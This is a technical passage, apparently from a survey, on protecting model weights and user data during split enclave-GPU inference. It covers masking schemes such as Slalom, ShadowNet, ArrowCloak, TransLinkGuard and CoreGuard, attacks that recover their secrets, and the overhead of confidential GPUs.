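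Someone watching the GPU learns nothing about x from (63, 3), because for every possible input exactly one pad would produce those numbers. Without the wrap-around, and with a pad from a limited range, an unusually large sum would point to a large input. Each pad must be used only once, because subtracting two inputs masked with the same pad cancels r and reveals the difference between the original inputs.

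Neural networks use fractions, so Tramèr and Boneh multiplied the weights and inputs by 2⁸, rounded them to whole numbers, and worked modulo 2²⁴ − 3. This lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point and required the GPU to use double-precision arithmetic, which is slower than the usual single precision.

Slalom can also detect false results from the GPU. The enclave picks a secret random vector s and computes Ws once in advance. For each result y that the GPU returns for an input x, the enclave tests whether y·s equals x·(Ws). In the example, s = (1, 2) gives Ws = (4, 10), and both sides equal 62. The test takes one multiplication per input number and one per output number. With two such tests per layer, the chance that a false result goes undetected in a 50-layer network is less than one in 22 billion. For VGG16, the precomputed values take 36 MB, against 550 MB for the weights,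 so they fit in an older SGX enclave.

With masking alone, Slalom was 13 times faster than the enclave alone at running VGG16, and with the tests added it was 10.7 times faster. Part of that gain comes from a weak baseline, because VGG16 does not fit in the machine's protected memory and the enclave had to keep swapping pages. Slalom also transferred more than 50 MB between the two chips for each image.

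Slalom hides the customer's data but not the weights. A designer can reuse its procedure to protect the weights, but also has to disguise W.

### Preparing the corrections in advance

The restore step takes little computation only because the enclave already has rW. Computing rW during inference would take as many operations as computing xW, so offloading would save nothing. The enclave can compute rW in advance because it picks r itself and W is the same for every input.

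Computing the corrections in advance moves this work to another time without reducing it. For one token of Llama-3-8B, the corrections for all 224 linear layers take about 14 billion operations, as many as running the token through those layers. At the enclave speeds given earlier, this takes from a fifth of a second to eight seconds per token. The corrections for each token contain 1.4 million numbers, or 5.5 MB in 32-bit form, so a 1,000-token conversation would use up 5.5 GB of them.

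The enclave can regenerate the pads from a short secret seed instead of storing them, and it can keep the corrections encrypted in ordinary memory or on disk. Tramèr and Boneh recommend this arrangement for data that arrives irregularly and then needs fast processing. A phone that prepares corrections while it charges overnight would fit that description. A server that is busy all day would gain little, because its enclave would spend as long preparing corrections as running the model itself. A company could prepare the corrections on its own machines, but it would then have to send the device 5.5 MB for every token the model handles.

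Saini and colleagues describe a shortcut that many practical systems take. At start-up, the enclave prepares a small fixed set of K pads with their corrections, and it makes each new pad as a random mixture of them. Because the layer is linear, the same mixture of the stored corrections gives the correction for the new pad, which takes K multiplications per output number. SOTER uses ten stored vectors in this way for its test computations. The shortcut removes nearly all the preparation and storage, but the pads are no longer independent, and Saini and colleagues exploited that to recover secrets.

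### ShadowNet: hiding the weights as well

In *ShadowNet* (2020, published at a security conference in 2023), Sun, Sun and colleagues adapted the procedure to phones, where the weights must be kept secret from the device's owner, who is the attacker. On their development board, programs in the enclave had 14 MB of memory, while the weights of the image classifier AlexNet take 242 MB.

They disguise each column w of a weight matrix (in an image network, each kernel) by multiplying it by a secret number λ and adding a column f of random numbers:

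ŵ = λw + f

The GPU then returns xŵ = λ(xw) + xf. To recover xw, the enclave needs xf, and this time it cannot prepare the correction early, because it does not know x until the model runs. Computing xf in the enclave would take as long as computing xw. Sun and colleagues therefore let the GPU compute it, with the random columns hidden among the disguised ones. For a layer with 64 columns, the whole process runs as follows:

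1. Before deployment, the model's owner draws 12 random columns.
2. The owner scales each of the 64 true columns by its own secret number and adds one of the 12 random columns, picked at random.
3. The owner shuffles the 64 disguised columns and the 12 random ones together and puts all 76 on the GPU. The enclave keeps the order, the pairings and the scale factors.
4. When the model runs, the enclave adds a fresh one-time pad to the layer's input and sends it out.
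5. The GPU multiplies the masked input by all 76 columns.
6. For each true column, the enclave finds the disguised output and the matching random output, subtracts one from the other and divides by λ.
7. The enclave subtracts the prepared correction for the pad, applies the non-linear steps and starts on the next layer.

The matrix from the Slalom example has columns (2, 4) and (1, 3). With scale factors 2 and 3 and one shared random column (5, 1), the disguised columns are (9, 9) and (8, 10). Without the pad, the input (3, 5) gives 72 and 74 when multiplied by the disguised columns and 20 when multiplied by the random column. The enclave recovers the original outputs by computing (72 − 20)/2 = 26 and (74 − 20)/3 = 18.

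Here the pad protects the weights, not the data. Without it, an attacker could solve for a layer's matrix from its inputs and outputs, as they could with a plain split. Sun and colleagues leave the first layer's input and the last layer's output unmasked because the owner already knows both.

They proved that someone who watches the GPU cannot tell which matrix in a set of candidates is the true one. They also conjecture that stealing the model takes about as many queries as it would with only black-box access. More random columns make the set of candidates larger, but the model's size and running time grow in proportion. Zhou and colleagues object that ShadowNet helps an attacker by putting part of its mask on the GPU, where only the position of the random columns is secret.

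Sun and colleagues timed four image networks on the board, with 20% extra columns and the linear layers running on the CPU outside the trusted execution environment.

| Network | Original weights | Data for the enclave's steps, mostly masks | Added time per image | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNets | 17 MB | 37 MB | 284 ms | 183% |
| ResNet-44 | 2.4 MB | 3.3 MB | 51 ms | 221% |
| MiniVGG | 20 MB | 2 MB | 48 ms | 178% |
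| AlexNet | 242 MB | 5 MB | 137 ms | 61% |

The overhead depends more on the size of the activations than on the size of the model. MobileNets has few weights but large activations, so its masks take up more space than its weights, and loading fresh masks took about 200 of the 284 added milliseconds. AlexNet, which has its weights in a few very large matrices with small inputs, slowed down least. ResNet-44 has few weights and small activations, and Sun and colleagues attribute its 221% overhead to the 44 switches between the processor's normal and secure states.

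Moving the linear layers to the GPU cut the running time of three protected networks by 9% to 13% but made ResNet-44 12% slower, because setting up a new GPU job for every layer took more time than the GPU saved. On this board, the GPU was only about twice as fast as the CPU even for unprotected networks.

The quality of the enclave code mattered far more. The enclave's part of MobileNets took 1,500 ms in the first version. Vector instructions, a better memory layout and loading weights in advance cut this to 81 ms, not counting the masks. The protected MobileNets gave the same top answer as the original on 99.0% of images, and ResNet-44 did so on 99.6%.

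### Four building blocks and the cost of undoing them

ShadowNet gives its random columns to the GPU to avoid a problem that affects every scheme that hides weights behind added noise. Suppose the GPU holds W + R, where R is a matrix of random numbers. This hides W very well, but the enclave has to subtract xR from every result. R is as large as W, so computing xR and storing R take as much computation and protected memory as running the layer inside the enclave. Zhou and colleagues call the construction "self-defeating". Slalom avoids the problem because it adds noise to the input, which lets the enclave compute the correction beforehand.

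Practical schemes therefore use masks with some structure that makes them cheap to undo. Zhou and colleagues show that most published schemes use only four:

- A column permutation puts the columns of W in a secret order. The outputs come back in the same order, and the enclave rearranges them.
- Column scaling multiplies each column by its own secret number, and the enclave divides each output by it.
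- A sparse mask S adds noise to a small fraction of the weights. The enclave subtracts xS, which takes one multiplication and one addition for each changed weight.
- A low-rank mask adds a matrix of the form ABᵀ, where A and B are as tall as W but only a few columns wide. The product changes every weight, but the enclave never has to build it. It computes xA, which is only a few numbers long, and multiplies that by Bᵀ.

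If A and B have k columns, undoing the low-rank mask on an n × n matrix takes 4nk operations per token. The layer itself takes 2n², so the ratio is 2k/n. The table applies these formulas to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, except in the last column, which gives times that Zhou and colleagues measured on a 768 × 768 layer with 768 tokens.

| Building block | Enclave operations per token | Share of the layer's operations | Measured time to undo |
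|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | none, only copying | 0% | 4.1 ms |
| Column scaling | 4,096 | 0.01% | 0.9 ms |
| Sparse mask on 1% of weights | about 340,000 | 1% | 7.4 ms |
| Low-rank mask, four columns | about 70,000 | 0.2% | 9.5 ms |

The operation counts don't match the times well. Permutation adds nothing to the count but took almost five times as long as scaling. The GPU finished the multiplication in about 0.24 ms, and undoing the masks took 4 to 40 times as long. The enclave ran Python code, and a more careful implementation would narrow the gap, as it did for ShadowNet.

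A designer can combine the blocks, and the costs simply add up. But stacking more of them soon stops producing anything new. Two shuffles in a row make one shuffle, two scalings make one scaling, and the sum of two low-rank masks is another low-rank mask. Zhou and colleagues prove that every affordable combination reduces to

(W + S + L) D Π,

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation.

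Many schemes also replace their masks periodically, so that an attacker who works out one set of secrets can't use it for long. Each change requires a new masked copy of every matrix. For Llama-3-8B, that means masking 7 billion weights again and sending the GPU about 7 GB at one byte per weight, which is too much to do for each answer.

GroupCover falls outside the four blocks. It divides the columns into groups and mixes the columns within each group. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows* (2025), put the computation needed to undo this at that of the original layer divided by the number of groups. With four groups, the enclave would do about a quarter of the computation it was supposed to hand over.

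### TSQP, LoRO and ArrowCloak

Three schemes from 2025 use these blocks in different ways. TSQP applies column scaling to quantised models, which store their weights as small whole numbers with separate scale factors. It keeps the scale factors in the enclave and gives the GPU only the whole numbers. Scaling alone has a weakness similar to SOTER's, so TSQP also retrains the model with a penalty that pushes its weights away from the public ones. According to Wang, Dong and colleagues, that penalty has to stay small or the model loses accuracy.

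LoRO, by Xiong, uses a low-rank mask, which changes every weight and needs no retraining. A separate dense mask for each matrix of Llama-3-8B would take about 7 GB at one byte per number, while Xiong gives 128 MB as the typical limit on protected memory. Low-rank factors with four columns for all 224 matrices would take about 42 MB at 32 bits per number. LoRO also builds the masks for all layers from a few shared factors. Xiong reports that this sharing cuts protected memory use from gigabytes to tens of megabytes, which avoids the delay of moving pages in and out.

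ArrowCloak, which Wang, Dong and colleagues propose, combines scaling, a permutation and a low-rank mask of the thinnest possible kind. Scaling and shuffling leave the direction of each column unchanged, and their own attack on earlier schemes depends on that. ArrowCloak changes the directions with a secret vector v, which is a random mixture of the layer's own columns. Each column w becomes

pw + qv,

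with its own secret numbers p and q, and the enclave then shuffles the columns. To restore the outputs, the enclave puts them back in order, computes the single number xv, subtracts q times that number from each output and divides by p.

With the matrix from the earlier examples, let v be the sum of the two columns, (3, 7). Using p = 2 and q = 1 for the first column and p = 3 and q = 2 for the second gives the masked columns (7, 15) and (9, 23). For the input (3, 5), the GPU returns 96 and 142, and xv is 44. The enclave then computes (96 − 44)/2 = 26 and (142 − 88)/3 = 18. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the enclave does about 20,000 operations per token, or 0.06% of the layer's operations.

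Wang, Dong and colleagues timed several schemes in the same software on a desktop with SGX and a GTX 1080 graphics card. For GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, running everything in the enclave took 23.3 seconds. Slalom took 4.3 seconds, TSQP 4.4, ShadowNet 6.0 and ArrowCloak 6.4. Slalom masks only the activations. Disguising the weights as well added 1% to Slalom's time in TSQP, 39% in ShadowNet and 47% in ArrowCloak. The researchers report no time for an unprotected GPU, so the slowdown compared with one can't be calculated from these results.

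Restoring the outputs took 41% of ArrowCloak's running time, the non-linear steps 23%, data transfer 20% and the GPU's own work 16%. In Zhou and colleagues' Python prototype, one BERT layer under ArrowCloak took 923 ms, and the GPU worked for only 6 ms of that. The GPU's share was much smaller in the prototype because the prototype passes data through network sockets, but in both cases the GPU was idle most of the time.

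### Crossings at every linear layer

All these schemes bring the activations back to the enclave after every linear layer, because the enclave holds the secrets that restore the output and the non-linear step that follows doesn't work on masked data. Each linear layer therefore needs one crossing out and one back, which gives the 448 crossings counted earlier for Llama-3-8B. A deeper model needs more crossings, while a wider model or a longer prompt only increases the amount of data transferred.

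Some linear layers can share a round trip. The query, key and value matrices take the same input, so the enclave can mask it once and collect all three outputs. Two of the three feed-forward matrices in a Llama layer also share an input. That leaves four round trips per transformer layer, or 256 one-way crossings across all layers. The transfer volume falls by only 15%, from 81,920 to 69,632 numbers per token and layer, because most of the traffic is the feed-forward block's wide intermediate vectors, which still have to be sent.

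A designer can also remove the non-linear step between two linear layers, merging them into one. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on MobileNet with Slalom's tests but without masking, and the speedup over the enclave alone rose from 3.6 to 6.4 times. This is harder in a transformer, because nearly every linear layer has a non-linear step after it. Wang, Guan and colleagues, in *SLIM*, describe the resulting choice between schemes with security guarantees, which are slow because they return to the enclave so often, and fast schemes that are not secure.

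### Where to run attention's token-to-token products

The blocks described so far apply to fixed weight matrices, but both matrices in attention's token-to-token products change with every input. A designer has to decide separately where to run these products.

Running the attention products in the enclave keeps everything hidden, but the work grows with the square of the prompt length. For an 8,192-token prompt in Llama-3-8B, these products alone take about 35 trillion operations, or roughly eight minutes at 70 billion operations per second.

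Sending the queries, keys and values to the GPU unmasked is fast, and according to Zhou and colleagues, many recent designs leave their multiplication to the GPU. But the queries are the layer's input multiplied by a secret matrix, so an attacker who also learns the input can solve for that matrix despite the masks on the linear layers.

Since a one-time pad does not work for these products, Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest applying ArrowCloak's idea to the rows. The enclave turns each query q into aq + bv and each key k into ck + du, where v and u are secret vectors shared by all rows and a, b, c and d are secret numbers that differ from row to row. The GPU's result for one pair is

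ac(q·k) + ad(q·u) + bc(v·k) + bd(v·u).

The enclave needs q·u once for each query, v·k once for each key and v·u only once. It can then recover each score q·k with about six operations, compared with 256 for the original product in one of Llama's 128-wide attention heads. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes another split, based on the threat to each part of the transformer.

The traffic still grows with the square of the prompt length. The next step, softmax, is non-linear and runs in the enclave, so the GPU returns a score for every pair of tokens in each of Llama-3-8B's 32 heads. The enclave then sends back the same number of proportions for the GPU to multiply by the values. At 128 tokens, this exchange adds about a tenth to the traffic of the linear layers. At about 1,300 tokens it equals that traffic, and at 8,192 tokens it is more than six times as large, or about half that if it leaves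 out the pairs in which a token attends to a later one. The volume is much smaller in decode, where each new token needs only one row of scores per head.

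## Unlocking the GPU's computation once per pass: TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard

ShadowNet, TSQP, LoRO and ArrowCloak send the activations back to the enclave after nearly every linear layer to remove noise or scaling. A secret reordering can stay in place for longer, because most non-linear steps in a transformer treat each number separately, so shuffling their input just shuffles their output in the same way. A designer can therefore shuffle the weights, have the enclave shuffle the activations to match, and let the GPU continue computing.

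The GPU then does all the large multiplications, including attention's token-to-token products, using weights that give wrong answers without the secret order. The enclave only performs authorisation, a short step that puts the activations into the order the locked weights need. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out in *TransLinkGuard* that a locked model needs the enclave again for every request, unlike an encrypted one.

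### Locking a matrix by reordering its rows

If the owner shuffles the rows of a weight matrix W, each number in the input x multiplies the wrong row unless x is shuffled the same way.

In matrix terms, the secret order is a permutation matrix π, a square grid of zeros with a single 1 in every row and column. Multiplying x by π reorders its numbers, and multiplying W by the transpose πᵀ reorders its rows to match. Because ππᵀ = I, the identity matrix, the two reorderings cancel:

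(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW.

Suppose x = (2, 1, 3) and W has the rows (1, 0, 2), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1). The true output is xW = (6, 10, 7). Let π have the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which moves the last number to the front. The owner puts the locked matrix πᵀW on the GPU, with the rows (0, 3, 1), (1, 0, 2) and (4, 1, 0). The authorised input xπ = (3, 2, 1) gives

3 × (0, 3, 1) + 2 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (4, 1, 0) = (6, 10, 7),

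which is correct. The original input (2, 1, 3) gives (13, 9, 4).

The owner can also shuffle the columns of W, which changes the order of the output. If the same π shuffles both rows and columns, the matrix πᵀWπ turns the authorised input into (7, 6, 10). This is the true output in the secret order, so it is already authorised as input to the next locked matrix.

The 4,096 rows of a matrix in Llama-3-8B can be ordered in 4,096! ways, a number with about 13,000 digits, compared with six ways for three rows. The enclave can store one such order in 8 KB.

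Shuffling is the weak point. If the GPU sent (2, 1, 3) to the enclave and got (3, 2, 1) back, an attacker watching the GPU could compare the two and work out the order. Most of the mechanisms in both designs are there to prevent this comparison.

### TransLinkGuard: a new order at almost every layer

TransLinkGuard gives each transformer layer its own secret order. In layer i, the activations arrive as xπᵢ, and the owner has already reordered the rows of the query, key and value matrices to match:

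W′_q = πᵢᵀW_q, W′_k = πᵢᵀW_k, W′_v = πᵢᵀW_v.

The reorderings cancel, so the queries, keys and values are exactly the same as in the original model. The GPU can then compute attention normally and keep the KV cache, without the softmax traffic of other masking schemes.

A transformer adds each block's input to its output (the residual connection), so both must be in the same order. The owner therefore shuffles the columns of attention's output matrix, W′_o = W_oπᵢ, to match the order of xπᵢ. Normalisation computes the same mean and spread in any order, but it also multiplies and shifts each position by learned numbers, so the owner shuffles those too.

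The order changes in the feed-forward block, where the enclave receives activations in order πᵢ and returns them in the next layer's order, πᵢ₊₁. A one-time pad hides the change. The first and last orders are the identity (no shuffle) so that the model can accept ordinary input and produce ordinary output. According to the published equations, this leaves the first layer's attention matrices in their original order on the GPU.

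A model with 32 layers therefore needs 31 authorisations. Li, Luo and colleagues count TransLinkGuard's crossings on four models, and each count equals 5 × (layers − 1), or 155 for Llama-3-8B.

The original equations describe a feed-forward block with two square matrices. Llama's block has three matrices, and its intermediate activations contain 14,336 numbers instead of 4,096. Saini and colleagues show how to apply the scheme to Llama by using the layer's order πᵢ for the first two matrices and a separate order ρᵢ, of length 14,336, for the third.

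### CoreGuard: carrying one order through the rest of the model

CoreGuard, by several of the same researchers, appeared at the NeurIPS conference (Li and colleagues, 2025). It uses a single secret order for every locked layer and removes all but one of the authorisations. The owner changes the weights in two ways:

- Matrices that take in a block's input get shuffled rows. These are W_q, W_k, W_v and W_m, the first feed-forward matrix, so that W′_m = πᵀW_m.
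- Matrices that produce a block's output get shuffled columns. These are W_o and W_n, the last feed-forward matrix, so that W′_n = W_nπ. The learned numbers in the normalisation steps follow the same order.

If f is the original layer and f′ the locked one, then

f′(xπ) = f(x)π.

The locked layer takes in shuffled activations and returns the correct result, shuffled in the same way. The next layer uses the same order, so it can start immediately, and so can every layer after it. Li, Luo and colleagues call this propagation.

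The simplest way to undo the shuffle at the end is to shuffle the rows of the final scoring matrix as well, so that the scores come out in the ordinary order. This would be unsafe in models that use one table both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the output, as some small models do, because an attacker could compare the plain copy of the table with the shuffled copy and recover π.

### The five crossings

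Authorisation happens in the feed-forward block just before the first locked layer. The GPU has computed the block's input y and its intermediate activations m, both in ordinary order. Li, Luo and colleagues write π for every shuffle because their equations treat all the widths as equal, but Llama's 14,336-wide activations need their own order, ρ, as in Saini and colleagues' version of TransLinkGuard. The owner locks this block's output matrix by its rows, as ρᵀW_n. The symbol p denotes a fresh one-time pad.

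| Crossing | Direction | Data | Numbers per token, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPU to enclave | m | 14,336 |
| 2 | Enclave to GPU | (m + p)ρ | 14,336 |
| 3 | GPU to enclave | n + pW_n | 4,096 |
| 4 | GPU to enclave | y | 4,096 |
| 5 | Enclave to GPU | zπ | 4,096 |

Between crossings 2 and 3, the GPU multiplies the padded, shuffled activations by the locked matrix:

(m + p)ρ · ρᵀW_n = mW_n + pW_n = n + pW_n.

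After crossing 4, the enclave subtracts the correction pW_n, which it has from an earlier preparation step, to get n. It adds y, normalises the sum to get the layer's true output z, shuffles z and returns zπ to the GPU, which runs the remaining layers without going back to the enclave.

The shuffle and the pad protect each other. Without the pad, an attacker could compare m with mρ and read off ρ, and without the shuffle, the attacker could subtract m from m + p to get the pad. An attacker who has ρ can unlock W_n, compute n and then z, and compare z with zπ to find π, which unlocks the rest of the model.

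The residual input y has to be sent to the enclave in its ordinary order and added there. If the GPU did the addition, it would need yπ as well as y, and the two together would reveal π. This separate transfer makes the total five instead of four. Crossings 3 and 4 go in the same direction, so a system that sent both activations in one message would need only four trips.

Li, Luo and colleagues also considered starting later, by applying the pad just before normalisation. They rejected this because normalisation preserves the numbers' ranking by size, so an attacker could match the previous layer's unprotected output with the shuffled result. Starting before W_n puts a large locked matrix between the activations an attacker can read and the ones that come back. The enclave has to remove the pad right after that matrix, because it can subtract a pad only if every operation on the padded activations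 is linear.

The number of crossings no longer depends on the model's depth. During decoding, the five crossings repeat for each new token, each carrying only that token's activations. By the researchers' count, the enclave does about 0.0002% of Llama-3-8B's operations.

### Why the step sits in the middle

Authorisation takes five crossings wherever in the model it happens, so the designer can choose its position based on security alone. Li, Luo and colleagues put it halfway through the model. In Llama-3-8B, they lock layers 17 to 32 and authorise in layer 16.

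Locking more layers does not necessarily make the model safer, because the locked layers are all shuffled in the same order and still work together as a network. The attacker lacks only the step that converts ordinary activations into shuffled ones. If that step came in the first layer, the attacker could train a replacement for that layer and use the other 31 unchanged. If it came near the end, the attacker would have nearly the whole model in plain form and would need to retrain only the last few layers. When the step is in the middle, each half is useless without the other, and the researchers argue that an attacker has to rebuild at least half of the network.

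CoreGuard tested where to put the authorisation step by moving it to every fourth layer in turn, in four language models, and letting an attacker fine-tune each result. The stolen copies performed much worse when the step was in the central layers than when it was near either end.

The argument holds only if the attacker cannot find π. Finding it would unlock all the later layers at once, because every locked matrix in them uses the same order. TransLinkGuard has a different secret for each layer, and it also locks most of the first half of the model, which CoreGuard leaves unlocked. A company that fine-tuned a public model would therefore expose half of its private changes by using CoreGuard. A designer could also authorise at a few points, with five crossings each, to get some of the benefit of both.

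### What the designers claim about security

Both papers begin with the number of possible orders, which is d!, where d is the width of the activations. That is too many to guess at random, but an attacker with related weights wouldn't need to guess, because shuffling moves whole rows or columns without changing the numbers in them. Zhou and colleagues class TransLinkGuard as a pure permutation, which relabels columns without mixing them.

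The designers also claim that the locked weights are useless without the enclave. Li, Luo and colleagues ran locked versions of four models on four tasks without authorisation, and all 16 combinations scored 0%. Random guessing would score about a third on one of the tasks, a set of medical questions with three possible answers, so the locked models evidently produced no usable answers.

An attacker can also fine-tune the locked weights. Li, Luo and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker the full training set for the task, and averaged the results over the same 16 cases. The stolen copy reached 1.17 times the black-box level against CoreGuard, 1.07 times against TransLinkGuard and 9.58 times when the model was unprotected. It reached 1.18 times against DTE, which runs the later half of the layers in the enclave. Under this attack, locking half the model on the GPU protected it as well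 as running that half in the enclave.

TransLinkGuard's own tests covered five models, from RoBERTa to Llama 2, and used a different attacker, who had less than 1% of the training data. Averaged over 20 cases, the attacker's copy reached 1.01 times the black-box level, against 2.50 times without protection. With a reduced version that locks only the first transformer layer, the copy reached 1.80 times the black-box level, almost the same as the 1.81 times for putting that layer in the enclave.

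These results apply to an attacker who trains on the locked weights without trying to work out the order. The two papers' figures for ShadowNet show how much this matters. *TransLinkGuard* put the attack at 2.23 times the black-box level, close to the level with no protection, because the attacker first decoded the weights with a method that Zhang and colleagues had used. *CoreGuard* put it at 1.09 times, apparently because its attacker used the disguised weights without decoding them.

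Li, Luo and colleagues tested two attacks on authorisation itself. In one, the attacker trained a substitute for π on the enclave's inputs and outputs, and the resulting copies scored between 0% and 3.5%. In the other, the attacker trained a new feed-forward block to replace the whole authorisation step. Across eight cases, it scored at most two points above the black-box level. The researchers say the first attack failed partly because small errors in the order ruin the model's output.

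They also argue that recovering π from an imprecise copy of the weights amounts to Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. A method for solving Learning With Errors would therefore also find π, but that doesn't mean an attacker needs one. If the copy is close enough, the attacker can find π by pairing each locked row with the most similar row in the copy.

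### Which claims rest on pads prepared in advance

The fine-tuning results don't depend on the pads, because the attacker in those tests only copies weights from the GPU. The claim that an attacker cannot learn the order by watching the enclave holds only if every pad is new. The claim that authorisation takes almost no time holds only if the correction pW_n is ready before the activations arrive. Both papers say that the enclave or the model's owner can compute the corrections offline, and they leave this work out of the runtime overhead.

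Saini and colleagues measured how much fresh pads slow inference. They implemented TransLinkGuard's protocol for Llama-3-8B on a server with SGX and an NVIDIA A100 GPU. With fresh pads, the first token after a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds. When the enclave mixed each pad from a small stored set, it took 3.61 seconds. With eight prompts at a time, the server generated 0.5 tokens per second with fresh pads and 18.6 with mixed ones. Across their tests, inference was 37 to 55 times slower with fresh pads.

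Most of the difference comes from multiplying the pad by the last feed-forward matrix, which takes up 224 MB as 32-bit integers. With ten stored pads, the enclave needs only about 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer. But this shortcut also let Saini and colleagues recover the secret orders.

CoreGuard has much less need for the shortcut, because it pads activations at one layer instead of 31. If the time scales with the number of authorisations, fresh pads would add about six seconds to a 128-token prompt on Saini and colleagues' machine. That is slow, but preparing the corrections in advance is manageable. Each token needs 4,096 correction numbers, or 16 KB in 32-bit form, so a 1,000-token conversation would use about 16 MB, compared with about 500 MB for TransLinkGuard and 5.5 GB for a scheme that masks all 224 linear layers. A true one-time pad is therefore far more practical with CoreGuard,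 provided that the device never runs out of pads and starts reusing old ones.

### Accuracy

Reordering the weights doesn't change their values, and the two shuffles cancel exactly in the equations, so a locked model should give the same answers as the original. Li, Luo and colleagues checked this by comparing the locked and original versions of Qwen2-0.5B, Gemma2-2B, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama-3-8B on mathematics, database queries, medical questions and reading comprehension. The scores were identical in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Four others changed by no more than 0.02 percentage points, and one of those four rose.

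The largest change was on the medical questions, where Llama-3-8B's score fell from 29.0% to 28.5%. All the scores on that task are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions, so the drop probably comes from a single answer.

The researchers attribute the changes to rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same 4,096 products in a different order can give a slightly different total. The pad also needs whole-number arithmetic, as in Slalom, which would add some more rounding. CoreGuard would have to use whole-number arithmetic for only one matrix multiplication per pass, so the effect on accuracy should be smaller than in schemes that pad every layer.

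## Protecting the GPU or NPU itself so that no split is needed

All these schemes are designed for an attacker who can read everything on the GPU. If a manufacturer builds the accelerator so that the machine's owner cannot read what is on it, most of the reason for splitting disappears. The whole model can run on the fast chip with its original weights, and nobody has to choose which layers to hide or how to disguise them. In the delay formula, the term for the enclave's arithmetic drops to almost zero.

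Keeping the whole model on the GPU also reduces data transfer, because little has to leave the GPU except the chosen tokens. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, put this at about 512 bytes per step for a server answering 128 prompts at once, or four bytes per prompt. Masking every linear layer of Llama-3-8B, by comparison, requires moving about 10 MB for each new token.

### How a confidential GPU works

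NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a protected mode, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré). It also needs an enclave on the CPU, because the program that loads the model and launches work on the GPU runs there and handles unencrypted weights and prompts. NVIDIA requires a CPU with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, so this enclave is a protected virtual machine.

The GPU reserves a region of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. Biderman and colleagues describe this memory as encrypted. Yin and Wang, who rely on an analysis by Gu and colleagues, describe it as unencrypted but protected by access controls, which fits their finding that the GPU computes at full speed in protected mode. The difference matters when the attacker owns the machine, because access controls stop software and other devices but would not stop someone who managed to physically tap the memory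 chips.

Neither protected area can give the other access to its memory, so data passes between them through a buffer in ordinary memory. The sender encrypts the data and writes it to the buffer, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. Anyone watching the connection sees only encrypted data.

The last part is attestation, a signed proof of what is running. Each chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into it. On request, the CPU and GPU sign reports stating that they are genuine and in protected mode, and the CPU's report includes a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with. A remote verifier can check the signatures and compare the fingerprint with the expected one.

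A company that wants to protect its weights can therefore ship the model encrypted. In a design that NVIDIA publishes, a key service releases the decryption key into protected memory only after the attestation succeeds. The machine's owner cannot decrypt the model file or inspect the running program. However, the company has to trust everything inside the virtual machine, including the operating system and the software that serves the model.

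### What the protection costs

*Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) describes TEEChat, a prototype that protects a user's prompts from the company running the server. It uses an H100 with a SEV-SNP processor, the same hardware used to protect weights. Unmodified PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, ran 1.87 times slower in protected mode. After the researchers optimised the GPU code and the data transfers, protection added about 1% to the delay for models with more than 30 billion weights.

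Model size probably accounts for part of that improvement. All work that the CPU launches on the GPU passes through encryption, and a larger model does more arithmetic per launch, so encryption takes a smaller share of the time. In a blog post on the same work, Biderman and colleagues compared models with 3, 8 and 32 billion weights on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using 256-token prompts and 48-token answers. Checking the attestation took two to six seconds at the start of each chat. Azure's virtual machines ran closed-source code, so users of the demonstration still had to trust Microsoft.

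Yin and Wang tested the newer Blackwell generation, mainly NVIDIA's B300, with TDX. They work at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, and most of their B300 figures come from single runs. A chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications took 7.04 seconds in protected mode and 7.03 seconds without it. In the main serving tests, protected mode cut throughput by 1% to 28%. In other serving tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash ran about 1.6 to 1.7 times slower, and GLM-4.7-Flash up to 2.4 times slower.

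| Measured by | Hardware | Workload | Effect of protected mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3 billion weights, average over batch sizes | 22% fewer queries per second |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 32 billion weights, average over batch sizes | 0.3% fewer queries per second |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% fewer tokens per second |
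| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, heavy load | 13% fewer tokens per second |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-35B, a mixture-of-experts model | 25% fewer tokens per second |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen2.5-3B, KV cache reloaded from the CPU | first token 131% later |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, and choosing them adds small transfers at every step. The loss depends on how often data crosses between the CPU and the GPU and how long the GPU waits for it, not on model size alone. The 27-billion-weight model lost 13% under heavy load, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B lost 1% when requests came slowly.

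### The 330-microsecond copy

Yin and Wang estimate that each copy from the CPU to the GPU takes about 330 microseconds to set up regardless of size, which is about 70 times as long as an SGX round trip. They inferred the figure from timings inside the virtual machine and could not observe the copying hardware directly. Splitting a model at every linear layer across this link would be impractical, because the 224 copies to the GPU for each token of Llama-3-8B would take 74 milliseconds in set-up alone. The figure does not apply to every kind of copy, since 32-byte copies from the GPU to the CPU took 40 microseconds in protected mode and 17 without it.

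Large copies are slower as well. One program could send 55 GB per second to an unprotected B300 and 11 GB per second to a protected one.

Software normally hides such delays by overlapping them with other work. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, copies out the results of one step while it prepares the next, which saves about 3 milliseconds per step on an unprotected B300. In protected mode, all of a program's copies share a few encrypted channels and have to queue. Yin and Wang found that small copies issued from sixteen parallel streams finished no faster than copies issued from one. The CPU also has to wait for copies that it would normally leave running in the background. In protected mode, trying to overlap the copies with other work made each step about 4 milliseconds slower.

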